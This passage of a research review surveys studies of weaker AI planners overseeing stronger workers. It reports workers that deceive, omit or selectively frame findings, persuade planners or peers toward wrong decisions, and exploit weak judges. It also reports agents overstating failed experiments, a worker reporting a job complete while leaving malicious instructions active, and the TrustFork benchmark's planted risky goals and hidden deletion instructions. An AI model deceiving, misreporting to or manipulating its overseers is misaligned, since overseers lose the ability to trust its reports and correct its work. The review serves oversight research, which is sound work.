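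Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested planners that receive only their workers' final answers. They asked four models to look up simple facts, such as when a book came out or how fast a country's economy grew. Each model either searched the web itself or acted as a planner and sent the questions to workers running the same model. On facts from before the models' training ended, a single agent and a planner that had to delegate were both right 77% of the time. On newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the planner 66%.

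The gap was wider when a website blocked access to a page. Single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for planners that had to delegate and 52% for planners that could choose whether to delegate. A single agent sees the block and can try another source, but a planner finds out only if the worker reports it. In one case, a planner told its worker to use the World Bank's website. The site blocked the worker, which didn't report this, and the planner kept making requests that hit the same block. Instructing workers to report such failures brought only limited gains.

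The planner and workers ran on the same model, so a capability gap cannot explain these losses. The planners caused some of them by writing false assumptions into their briefs. GPT-5 was asked when *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, came out, and it told its worker to find the release year of a film with that title. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913, and the planner gave that as its answer. The planner had no way to know that the date was a guess or that the worker had seen the right book.

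The loss can also build up within a single project. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents do research on their own. Even when the experiments had clearly failed, the write-ups mentioned only the most positive indicators. The paper traces this to agents that judged the results from report files written earlier in the project without opening the raw logs, so an optimistic early summary became the evidence for the final paper.

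A worker can also send some of the evidence with its conclusion. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system whose workers can pause and ask the planner for a change, such as a new tool or a narrower task. Each message describes the worker's situation, makes a request and includes the key tool outputs that support it. Across three benchmarks, the system's success rate was on average 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative's. Feng and colleagues credit this to workers getting changes while they were still working, so the result doesn't show how much the evidence helped. These workers' requests also served the planner's goal. A biased worker can select the supporting evidence as easily as the conclusion.

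### Finding what a summary leaves out

Omissions in a summary are much harder to find than false statements, because an omission leaves no sentence to compare with the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, note that a summary can be fully supported by its source and still lack a decision or condition that the reader needs.

Their method starts from the source instead. It replaces one fact, such as "a small patch fixes all five defects", with an alternative, such as "a small patch fixes two of the five defects", and measures how likely a language model would be to write the same summary from each version. Changing the fact should make the summary noticeably less likely if the summary covers that fact, and should make little difference if it doesn't. Karkehabadi and colleagues found the approach promising, but it still has trouble recognizing when different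 wordings mean the same thing. Someone also has to choose which facts to test, and a planner with no information about the patch cannot choose to test that fact.

*OmitEHR* (2026) checks AI summaries of hospital records for omissions. It counts a sentence in the record as an omission if the sentence belongs in the summary but its content does not appear there. To judge whether a sentence belongs, it uses clinicians' past summaries to estimate the probability that a clinician would have included it.

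Planners would need a different standard, because what matters in a worker's record depends on the decision being made. A patch may be a trivial detail in a general description of a module, but the decision whether to rewrite the module depends on it. Most new plans also lack an archive of expert summaries. A developer could ask a strong model to judge which findings would change the plan, but would then have to trust that model's selection instead of the worker's.

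### The same facts in different words

A report can include every relevant fact and still influence the planner through its wording. A worker might write that a repair has a 70% chance of fixing the module, or that it has a 30% chance of not fixing it. A planner that reasoned correctly would make the same choice either way. When this kind of rewording changes people's choices, psychologists call it a framing effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) uses pairs like this, along with a neutral version, to test the advice language models give on high-stakes decisions.

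Language models can show very large framing effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a group vote in which each voter's own interest conflicted with the group's, and described the same choice in two logically equivalent ways. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time when the wording emphasized the risk to the individual, and 68.8% of the time when the wording was more cooperative. The size of the effect varied widely between model families. This was one scenario, and such results can be hard to interpret because, as *Framing Matters* (2026) warns, studies of language models often mix up framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts.

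More information does not reliably remove the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), six models chose between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with further information. The difference in choices between the two wordings narrowed in most models. But the wording still swayed the choice in ten of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Six were inconclusive, and in only two did the difference stay within the researchers' ten-point threshold. So a planner that opened a few more of the worker's files might still be influenced by how the worker described the choice.

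The limit of 60 rewrites holds only for a planner that responds to the facts. If the planner's choice depends on how those facts are worded, a worker could get more rewrites without hiding anything. More capable planners may be less affected, since the same study cites work by Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models are largely insensitive to whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss. A small planner that answers quickly may still be sensitive to wording.

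## How strong workers persuade a weaker planner

Besides choosing and wording its findings, a strong worker can argue for a decision. Suppose the worker in the running example mentions the small patch this time, but adds that the patch is unsafe because two parts of the program might then write to the same file at once. The argument is wrong because the program already prevents this. A planner as capable as the worker could notice the mistake by reading the code, but a weaker planner may know only that simultaneous writes are a real problem in many programs, and so accept the argument and order a rewrite.

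The worker's confident writing makes this worse, apart from any trust its name earns. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one deliberately misleading agent in a group of debating models. Its coherent, confident arguments lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Looking up supporting documents, even poor ones, could make its flawed arguments seem more credible.

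A strong worker may also learn to predict what its planner will accept, either by reasoning about the planner or through training, if developers reward reports that planners approve. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained models to win debates before a weaker judge. Accuracy on mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

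Most of the evidence on persuasion across a capability gap comes from experiments in which a weak judge answers a question after hearing from a stronger model. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can supervise more capable systems. The judge resembles a planner and the stronger model a worker, except that the judge answers a single question and has no plan to revise.

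### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually assign it the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise, without telling the judge which. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Developers could use opposed advisers as a safeguard, but a planner usually gets one report on each subtask. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that deciding whether to accept a single model's answer has the structure of consultancy.

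*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers. The advisers could read the story, but the judges saw only the advisers' arguments, in which software marked the quotations that really came from the story.

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
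|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A judge would be right 50% of the time by believing every consultant, so the model judges gained very little from consultancy. Human judges most often went wrong because they failed to get a misleading consultant to reveal the key passages.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model select the most convincing one. This made judges less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. In debate, more persuasive advisers made judges more accurate. A worker that drafts several reports and sends the one its planner is most likely to accept would be doing something similar to what the consultants did.

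These advisers knew more than the judges but did not necessarily reason better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested other kinds of gap, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science. The judge could see everything the adviser saw in six tasks. The advisers were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three of the four judges were weaker models.

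Debate again beat consultancy on every task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than it did by itself.

Kenton and colleagues also analyzed the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases the consultant is closer to an ordinary worker, whose report usually matches its own answer. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judges, the consultant's own answer was right 84% of the time, but its arguments were equally convincing to the judges whether it was right or wrong.

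A judge like that adds nothing by being cautious. If the adviser is right with probability c and the judge agrees with probability r regardless, the judge's accuracy on a two-answer question is

rc + (1 − r)(1 − c).

If the adviser is right 84% of the time (c = 0.84), a judge that always agrees is also right 84% of the time. A judge that agrees 90% of the time, regardless of whether the argument is right, is right only 77% of the time. Doubting the adviser helps only if the judge doubts wrong arguments more often than right ones.

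### How accuracy changes with the gap

This problem persists with newer models. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser and asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two claims, heard the arguments, and chose again.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after a consultancy with a stronger model, though this is a harsh test because the consultant argued for the false claim half the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, from 72% to 47.5%, slightly below chance. The other six model judges showed no statistically clear change after debate.

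Those two results fit the idea that a wider gap makes a judge easier to mislead, but the human results do not. The human judges had no expertise in the topics, yet debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. Consultancy barely changed it, from 51% to 49%.

Whether a judge checks an argument may matter more than how well it can solve the problem itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and then defend its solutions to a weaker judge. The model was not told to defend wrong answers, so any errors in its solutions were mistakes it had made itself. In consultancy, its arguments made judges more likely to approve its solution whether or not the solution was correct. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

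The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy, and how often the judge checked the arguments in debates that it judged correctly. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving every solution.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checks arguments |
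|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash was much worse than its adviser at solving the problems, but it checked the critic's objections and benefited from them. The judge gpt-oss-20B was only slightly worse than its adviser and gained almost nothing from its critic. After a consultancy, it checked arguments in 82% of its correct verdicts, but with a critic present it mostly summarized both sides. Its critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could offer little help. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat this explanation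 as a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer can't estimate a planner's risk just by comparing its problem-solving scores with its workers'.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict success from the size of the gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gave models Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If the overseer has a rating of G in a particular game and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

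1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would therefore win about 9% of the time. But a model may be much better or worse at overseeing than its general ability suggests, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate line for each role, showing how a model's rating in that role rises with its general ability. They took the measure of general ability from a public chatbot ranking.

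In debate, judges with more general ability did better, while more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer. This is encouraging for debate, but unlike the debaters, a worker reporting alone has no opponent. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants, who also argue without an opponent, misled judges more.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, even with intermediate models that each oversee a slightly stronger one. They estimate 51.7% for debate, where guessing would give about 50%, and 10.0% for a game in which the overseer inspects a program for a flaw that its opponent has hidden. The second game is closer to a planner reviewing a worker's code, though the researchers instructed the opponent to hide the flaw. More capable opponents won more often because they more often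 produced a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it. These estimates extrapolate from models available by early 2025, so they are weak evidence about any particular pair of models today.

### Redirecting another agent's research

The judges in these experiments answer a question and stop, but a planner has to keep working. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could change the direction of another's project in *Inter-Agent Influence*. Two AI agents shared a forum, a leaderboard and a set of files while they each researched how to use weaker models to train stronger ones. In some runs, Smith and colleagues secretly told one agent to persuade the other to take up an unproductive line of research.

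Afterwards, a grading model read the target's whole session and the forum, and scored from 0 to 1 how far the target's final direction had shifted towards the one the persuader wanted. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction. Persuasion raised the rate of these changes by 21 percentage points overall. The increase was statistically clear in 12 of the 23 pairings of persuader and target, and no pairing showed a clear decrease.

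The effect was largest, at over 62 points, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself. A persuader therefore does not need to be more capable than its target. Results depended heavily on the persuader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast each had large effects on at least two of the three targets, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no measurable effect. The models' willingness to follow the instruction may explain some of this difference, since a model that won't try to mislead another model will have little effect however persuasive it could be.

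The experiment is closer to steering than the judging studies are, because the persuader changed what the target worked on next. But the agents were peers, so neither had the right to assign the other's work. A planner has more authority, though in the paper's separate approval experiments, every model tested got overseers to approve requests they would otherwise have rejected. The persuaders were also following instructions, so these results cannot show how often an ordinary worker would try to redirect a project.

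### Whether weaker models are easier to persuade

Some evidence suggests that weaker models are easier to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite work by Zhao and colleagues that found larger models, and models that reason before answering, harder to persuade. If weaker models were always easier to persuade, a developer could make a system safer by choosing a more capable planner.

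Suttle and Lillis tested 20 configurations of judge models on 15 appeal cases that had divided the real judges. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for randomly assigned sides, and three of them also served as judges. Every judge ruled for some advocates more often than others, whereas each advocate would have won half its cases if the quality of advocacy made no difference. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Across all pairings, the more successful advocate won roughly 60–63% of the time with large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges. With large open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which usually do somewhat worse on standard tests, it mostly won 65–70% of the time.

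Other results go against the simple rule. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that small models gave in almost completely when another party argued against their answers. Yet the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted better than the 72-billion-parameter version, by 16.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that more extensive training to be helpful and safe may have made the larger model more agreeable. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the best persuaders were Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, both fairly small, and they were also among the easiest to persuade. DeepSeek-R1 was among the hardest to persuade but only average as a persuader.

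Researchers also mean different things by persuadability. A model is wrong to drop a correct answer under pressure. But the cases used by Suttle and Lillis had no agreed right answer, so a judge that responded to better arguments may have been judging well. A weak judge can also seem hard to persuade because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. If it favors whichever side it reads first, for example, better advocates will win no more often than worse ones. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that this explains why some of their judges seemed hard to persuade.

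A weaker planner is therefore probably easier to persuade on average, but size is a poor predictor of how a particular planner will behave. A developer would have to test the planner with the workers it will use, on tasks with known answers, and count the good recommendations it rejects as well as the bad ones it accepts.

### The cost of ignoring a strong worker

Strong workers also persuade planners of true things, which is the main reason for having them. Even the consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment raised people's accuracy from 60% to 78%, although half of them were arguing for the wrong answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which people worked through difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot. They did much better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot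 did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes while still learning from it.

Results from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, suggest how much accuracy a weak model would lose by ignoring its advisers. They tested two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on expert-level questions where two strong advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges answered only 19.6% correctly on their own, but 57.0% after reading independent arguments from both advisers. They scored 49.2% after a debate between the advisers, and 62.1% after a discussion in which the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement and could change their minds. If the judges had known which adviser was better and always followed it, they would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes advisers that are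 trying to be accurate.

A planner can listen to a worker more safely if true arguments persuade it more than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued with people for both true and false answers. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive either way. False arguments did worse than true ones only when people were already confident of the right answer. But people's confidence was unreliable, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If models respond similarly, a planner would be least protected on the questions it sends to a stronger worker because it cannot answer them itself.

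Making the planner more skeptical would not solve this. The biased worker from the earlier example recommends rewriting 28 of the 70 modules that need only repair and nearly all of the 30 that need rewriting. A planner that always follows this worker is right 71.4% of the time. Suppose the developer tells the planner to be skeptical, and it rejects half of the recommendations to rewrite but can't tell which are sound. It orders 14 fewer needless rewrites, but it also repairs about 15 modules that need rewriting, so its accuracy falls slightly, to 70.7%. With an honest worker, the same skepticism would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 85%. If the planner could recognize and reject half of the biased worker's unsound recommendations while accepting all the sound ones, it would be right 85.4% of the time.

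## What the planner does when reports agree or conflict

A planner that can't evaluate one worker's argument could send several workers to the same module and compare their reports. Suppose the module has a 30% chance of needing a rewrite, and each worker recommends one for 80% of the modules that need it and, by mistake, for 20% of those that need only repair. One recommendation raises the chance that the module needs a rewrite to 63%. Five would raise it to 99.8% if the workers' errors were independent. But if the workers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 63%.

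### How much agreement is worth

Copies of a model do differ a little, because models choose their words partly at random. Let r be the correlation between two workers' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If n workers are equally accurate and every pair has the same r, the average of their reports is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

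independent reports. Five reports with r = 0.6 therefore count as about 1.5. Adding more workers barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

The formula describes averages, and a unanimous vote can be even weaker evidence than the formula implies. If all five workers make one shared judgment in 60% of cases and judge independently in the rest, r is also 0.6. Five matching recommendations then raise the chance that the module needs rewriting to only 69%, compared with 63% for a single recommendation.

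Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model gives the same answer repeatedly and is still wrong. Participants in a graduate course put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but only 36% of its answers that met the same threshold were wrong. For every model tested, more consistent answers were more often right, though some of the consistency came from a tendency to pick options in certain positions.

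Using workers from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

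Better models may also share more of their remaining mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

For two workers, it is possible to calculate exactly how often they accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability as

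p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each one accepts false claims. Suppose two workers each wrongly recommend rewriting 20% of the modules that need only repair. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 4% of these modules. With r = 0.36 both are wrong about 10%, and with r = 0.26 about 8%. These were the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same model family and from different families, in one of their tests on 15 open models. Keeping r at 0.36 but cutting each worker's error rate to 15% would do more, reducing shared errors to about 7%.

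Their measurements fit this. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced how often both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A mixed pair can easily include a less accurate model, which cancels the benefit of more varied errors.

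A planner can sometimes detect a shared error without knowing the right answer. For example, two workers might both say that the module needs a rewrite but, when asked separately, both say that a repair would be enough. These answers contradict each other, so both workers must be wrong on the same question. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. However, workers that consistently favor the wrong option pass this check.

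With larger groups, the correlation between pairs can understate how often everyone fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. This comparison rests on only 17 problems. When every worker is wrong, a planner cannot find the right answer by choosing among theirs.

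All of these studies measure mistakes, but a bias that workers share from training, such as favoring rewrites, would also make them agree, even if they never coordinated.

### Why differently biased workers can help

Disagreement can be useful if the planner knows what each worker wants. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that a decision-maker can often learn everything from two biased experts, even if neither would tell the truth alone. An earlier draft (Battaglini, 1999) gives the example of the US House of Representatives debating the Clean Air Act in 1977. The car industry and environmental groups both knew more than the House, and both were strongly biased, but on different parts of the question.

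Suppose the planner must decide how many hours to spend on rewriting and how many on testing. Both workers know that the right answer is 10 hours of rewriting and 4 of testing. Worker X would like three more hours of each. Worker Y would like three more hours of rewriting and three fewer of testing. The planner asks X only for the difference between the two numbers and Y only for their total.

If Y truthfully reports a total of 14, X can only move hours between rewriting and testing. X's favorite plan is 13 and 7, and the closest plan to it that adds up to 14 is 10 and 4, so X does best by truthfully reporting a difference of 6. Y's favorite plan is 13 and 1. If the difference is fixed at 6, the closest plan to Y's favorite is also 10 and 4, so Y does best by truthfully reporting 14. The planner therefore gets the right answer, 10 and 4, even though both workers preferred other plans.

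In general, the planner lets each worker influence the plan only in directions perpendicular to that worker's bias. In this simple version, where a worker cares only about how far the plan is from its favorite, the size of the bias doesn't matter. But the planner has to know the direction of each bias, and the workers have to know the right answer. The workers also have to report separately, or meet a further condition if one hears the other first.

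The biases must also point in different directions that aren't exact opposites, so two copies of one model with the same bias would not help. The method needs at least two issues, so it doesn't work for a single yes-or-no choice such as whether to rewrite or repair. Battaglini found that with only one issue, any arrangement that reveals everything fails if the experts have even a tiny chance of error.

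The planner must also combine the reports correctly, which people find difficult. In *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016), two biased experts advised a decision-maker who was looking for one correct point among 129,600. In the easiest version, each expert was biased on only one issue, so the decision-maker could follow each expert on the other. Almost a quarter of decisions were exactly right, and many more were close. When each expert's bias affected both issues, as with X and Y, decision-makers did much worse. They treated the issues separately and ignored what the reports on one revealed about the other.

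Vespa and Wilson suggest presenting decisions in a form closer to the easy version. For a planner, this would mean asking each worker only about matters in which it has no stake. They also cite Ambrus and Takahashi, who show that full revelation can fail when the possible answers have limits, as hours of work do.

### One deceptive model among several

Language models often use conflicting reports poorly. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a design called a mixture of agents. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the second group's answers. Like a planner, the aggregator relies on other models' reports, but it answers a single question and doesn't assign work.

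In one test, the aggregator had to answer a question about a story it couldn't read. Honest models knew the right answer and argued for it, while a deceptive model was told to promote a wrong answer and attack the right one. When the aggregator was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one deceiver in the second group lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 71.8%. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 87.8% with 70 billion parameters, and from 99.0% to 91.8% with 405 billion.

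A larger aggregator was therefore safer in this test, but on open-ended questions one deceiver did about the same damage regardless of the aggregator's size. The deceiver's own ability also mattered, though the damage didn't rise steadily with its size. With a 70-billion-parameter aggregator, making a 405-billion-parameter contributor deceptive instead of honest lowered the system's win rate against a reference model by 11.3 points. An 8-billion-parameter deceiver lowered it by 7.0 points, and a mid-sized one by only 4.5.

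The worst result came when each model had read only part of the story, much as workers on separate subtasks see only part of a project. When Mixtral, another open model, was the aggregator, one deceiver cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Wolf and colleagues restored it to 82% by grouping the second group's three reports by similarity and discarding the minority. This works when honest models that agree outnumber the deceiver. If two of three workers shared a mistake, the filter would discard the only correct report.

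### When a contradicted worker stays in charge

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests planners that have to assign work as well as read reports. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 security scenarios, such as freeing disk space with a cleaning tool that deletes far too much. The planner has four workers and can inspect or change files only through them. The researchers secretly give one worker a risky goal, which is to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or gain control of the work. The other three serve the user.

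The researchers tested eight planners, a flagship model and a cheaper one from each of four companies. They collected 27,826 valid runs in three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). A language model graded the runs, and on the main measure its verdicts matched those of human experts in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

When another worker contradicted the risky response, the planner still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of planner and harness. The rates for individual combinations ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. "Acted on" includes accepting the advice as well as letting it determine an action, so not all of these cases ended in harm. Kimi-K3 acted on the contradicted response 92.0% of the time, yet its runs had the lowest score for final harm. The risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs, an average of fewer than 50 per combination,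 so the rates for individual planners may be imprecise.

Often nothing contradicted the risky worker. Under OpenCode, there was no evidence against any response in 73.2% of tasks when planners could choose how many workers to consult, and in 48.8% even when they had to consult all four.

In tasks where at least one worker gave an unsafe response, consulting all four workers reduced the rate at which the planner adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread through the run fell by only five percentage points. The extra reports often supported the risky worker. Evidence in its favor appeared in 64.5% of tasks, up from 39.0%, while evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%. When all four had reported and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

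A second worker sent to check the first can repeat its mistake, as happened in one run. The planner had four copies of Minimax-M2.5 as workers, and a web page they needed contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first worker read the page and deleted the file. The planner then sent a second worker to check, which read the same page and ran the same deletion. The researchers had given the risky goal to only one of the four workers.

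The harness also limited which reports reached the planner. The planner received a safer response in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every worker the planner requested. Some failures therefore came from missing reports rather than the planner's judgment.

### Labels and late corrections

Planners in TrustFork usually see a label for each worker, such as its model name, its price tier or whether it belongs to the planner's own model family. In some tasks the researchers falsified these labels. The planner obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

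Even when the planner had received contradicting evidence, swapping two workers' model names raised its adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%. However, in the paper's side-by-side examples, the set of workers changed along with the names, so some of the differences may come from the workers themselves.

Early corrections were far more useful than late ones. When all four workers had reported and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the planner changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. Once a worker had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

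The source of the correction also seemed to matter. After a contradiction from a worker in the planner's own model family, the planner still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the contradiction came from another family. The comparison is confounded because the planner had consulted the risky worker first in 61.2% of the same-family cases and 23.6% of the others. In the same-family cases, the planner may have switched less often because it had already settled on the risky response.

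The researchers tried three interventions with Minimax-M3 as the planner. They hid the labels, verified that each label was genuine, or blocked all file changes until the worker had made a fresh read-only check. The table gives the average severity of harm at the end of a run, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Intervention | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hidden labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
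| Verified labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

None of the three approaches (hiding labels, verifying labels, and checking first) reduced final harm in every harness. Hiding labels helped most overall, improving 20 of 24 results, including how often the planner noticed the danger. Verifying labels increased harm in every harness, perhaps because a genuine label made a risky worker more credible. Checking first improved most other measures under OpenCode and Pi but more than doubled the time per task under OpenCode. The worker about to make the change could do the check itself, so the check was not an independent second opinion.

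### Cheaper planners

TrustFork also lets us compare flagship and cheaper planners. The first pair of scores below measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far the planner failed to revise its decisions after new evidence. The second pair shows how often it acted on a risky response that another worker had contradicted.

| Harness | Flagship / cheaper planner | Failure to revise | Acted on contradicted response |
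|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6-Sol / GPT-5.6-Luna | 9.3 / 14.7 | 48.6% / 75.1% |
| OpenCode | Kimi-K3 / Kimi-K2.6 | 13.3 / 16.4 | 92.0% / 100.0% |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.2 / GLM-4.7 | 13.8 / 36.6 | 77.0% / 86.1% |
| OpenCode | Minimax-M3 / Minimax-M2.5 | 14.0 / 37.8 | 77.7% / 76.0% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.2 / GLM-4.7 | 9.1 / 40.2 | 66.7% / 57.7% |
| OpenClaw | Minimax-M3 / Minimax-M2.5 | 25.5 / 49.7 | 48.0% / 90.9% |
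| Pi | GPT-5.6-Sol / GPT-5.6-Luna | 8.6 / 12.2 | 55.4% / 53.1% |
| Pi | Minimax-M3 / Minimax-M2.5 | 13.8 / 43.2 | 65.3% / 83.1% |

In all eight pairs, the cheaper planner was worse at revising its decisions and its runs ended with more harm. But it acted on contradicted responses more often in only five of them. The harness can matter as much as the planner, since Luna did much worse than Sol under OpenCode but slightly better under Pi.

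Under OpenCode, Luna's runs ended with more harm than Sol's (27.6 against 20.5), even though Luna's workers gave slightly safer responses. Worse advice from workers might make a cheap planner do worse, but it doesn't explain this result.

These scores still don't isolate the effect of a capability gap. Each planner worked with four sets of workers, two from its own tier and two from the other, so in some tasks a cheap planner directed flagship workers. That arrangement matters most here, but *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* gives no separate results for it.

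The paper does describe one such run, with Luna as the planner and Sol and Kimi-K3 among its workers. The user wanted documentation for an installed tool that contained hidden malicious instructions. Luna let Sol edit the files and assigned Kimi-K3 a read-only review. Sol labeled the instructions as security-sensitive but left them working, and Kimi-K3 warned that they were still active. Luna passed the warning to Sol, but Sol kept the instructions and reported the job complete. Luna accepted the report.

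The researchers had told one of the workers to disregard the risk, but the run still shows a weak planner receiving a correct warning about a stronger worker and letting that worker decide. The researchers recorded which models filled each role, so they could calculate how often this happened in their existing runs.

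## Whether workers can coordinate through hidden signals

Workers that share a mistake will agree without trying to. They might also agree because each one fits its report to what it expects the others to report. Suppose the planner will replace the software's whole storage system only if the workers on two different modules both blame it. Each worker gains two points if the replacement goes ahead. A worker that blames the storage system alone loses one point, because the other report contradicts it. If a worker thinks there is a probability p that the other will blame the storage system, doing the same is worth on average

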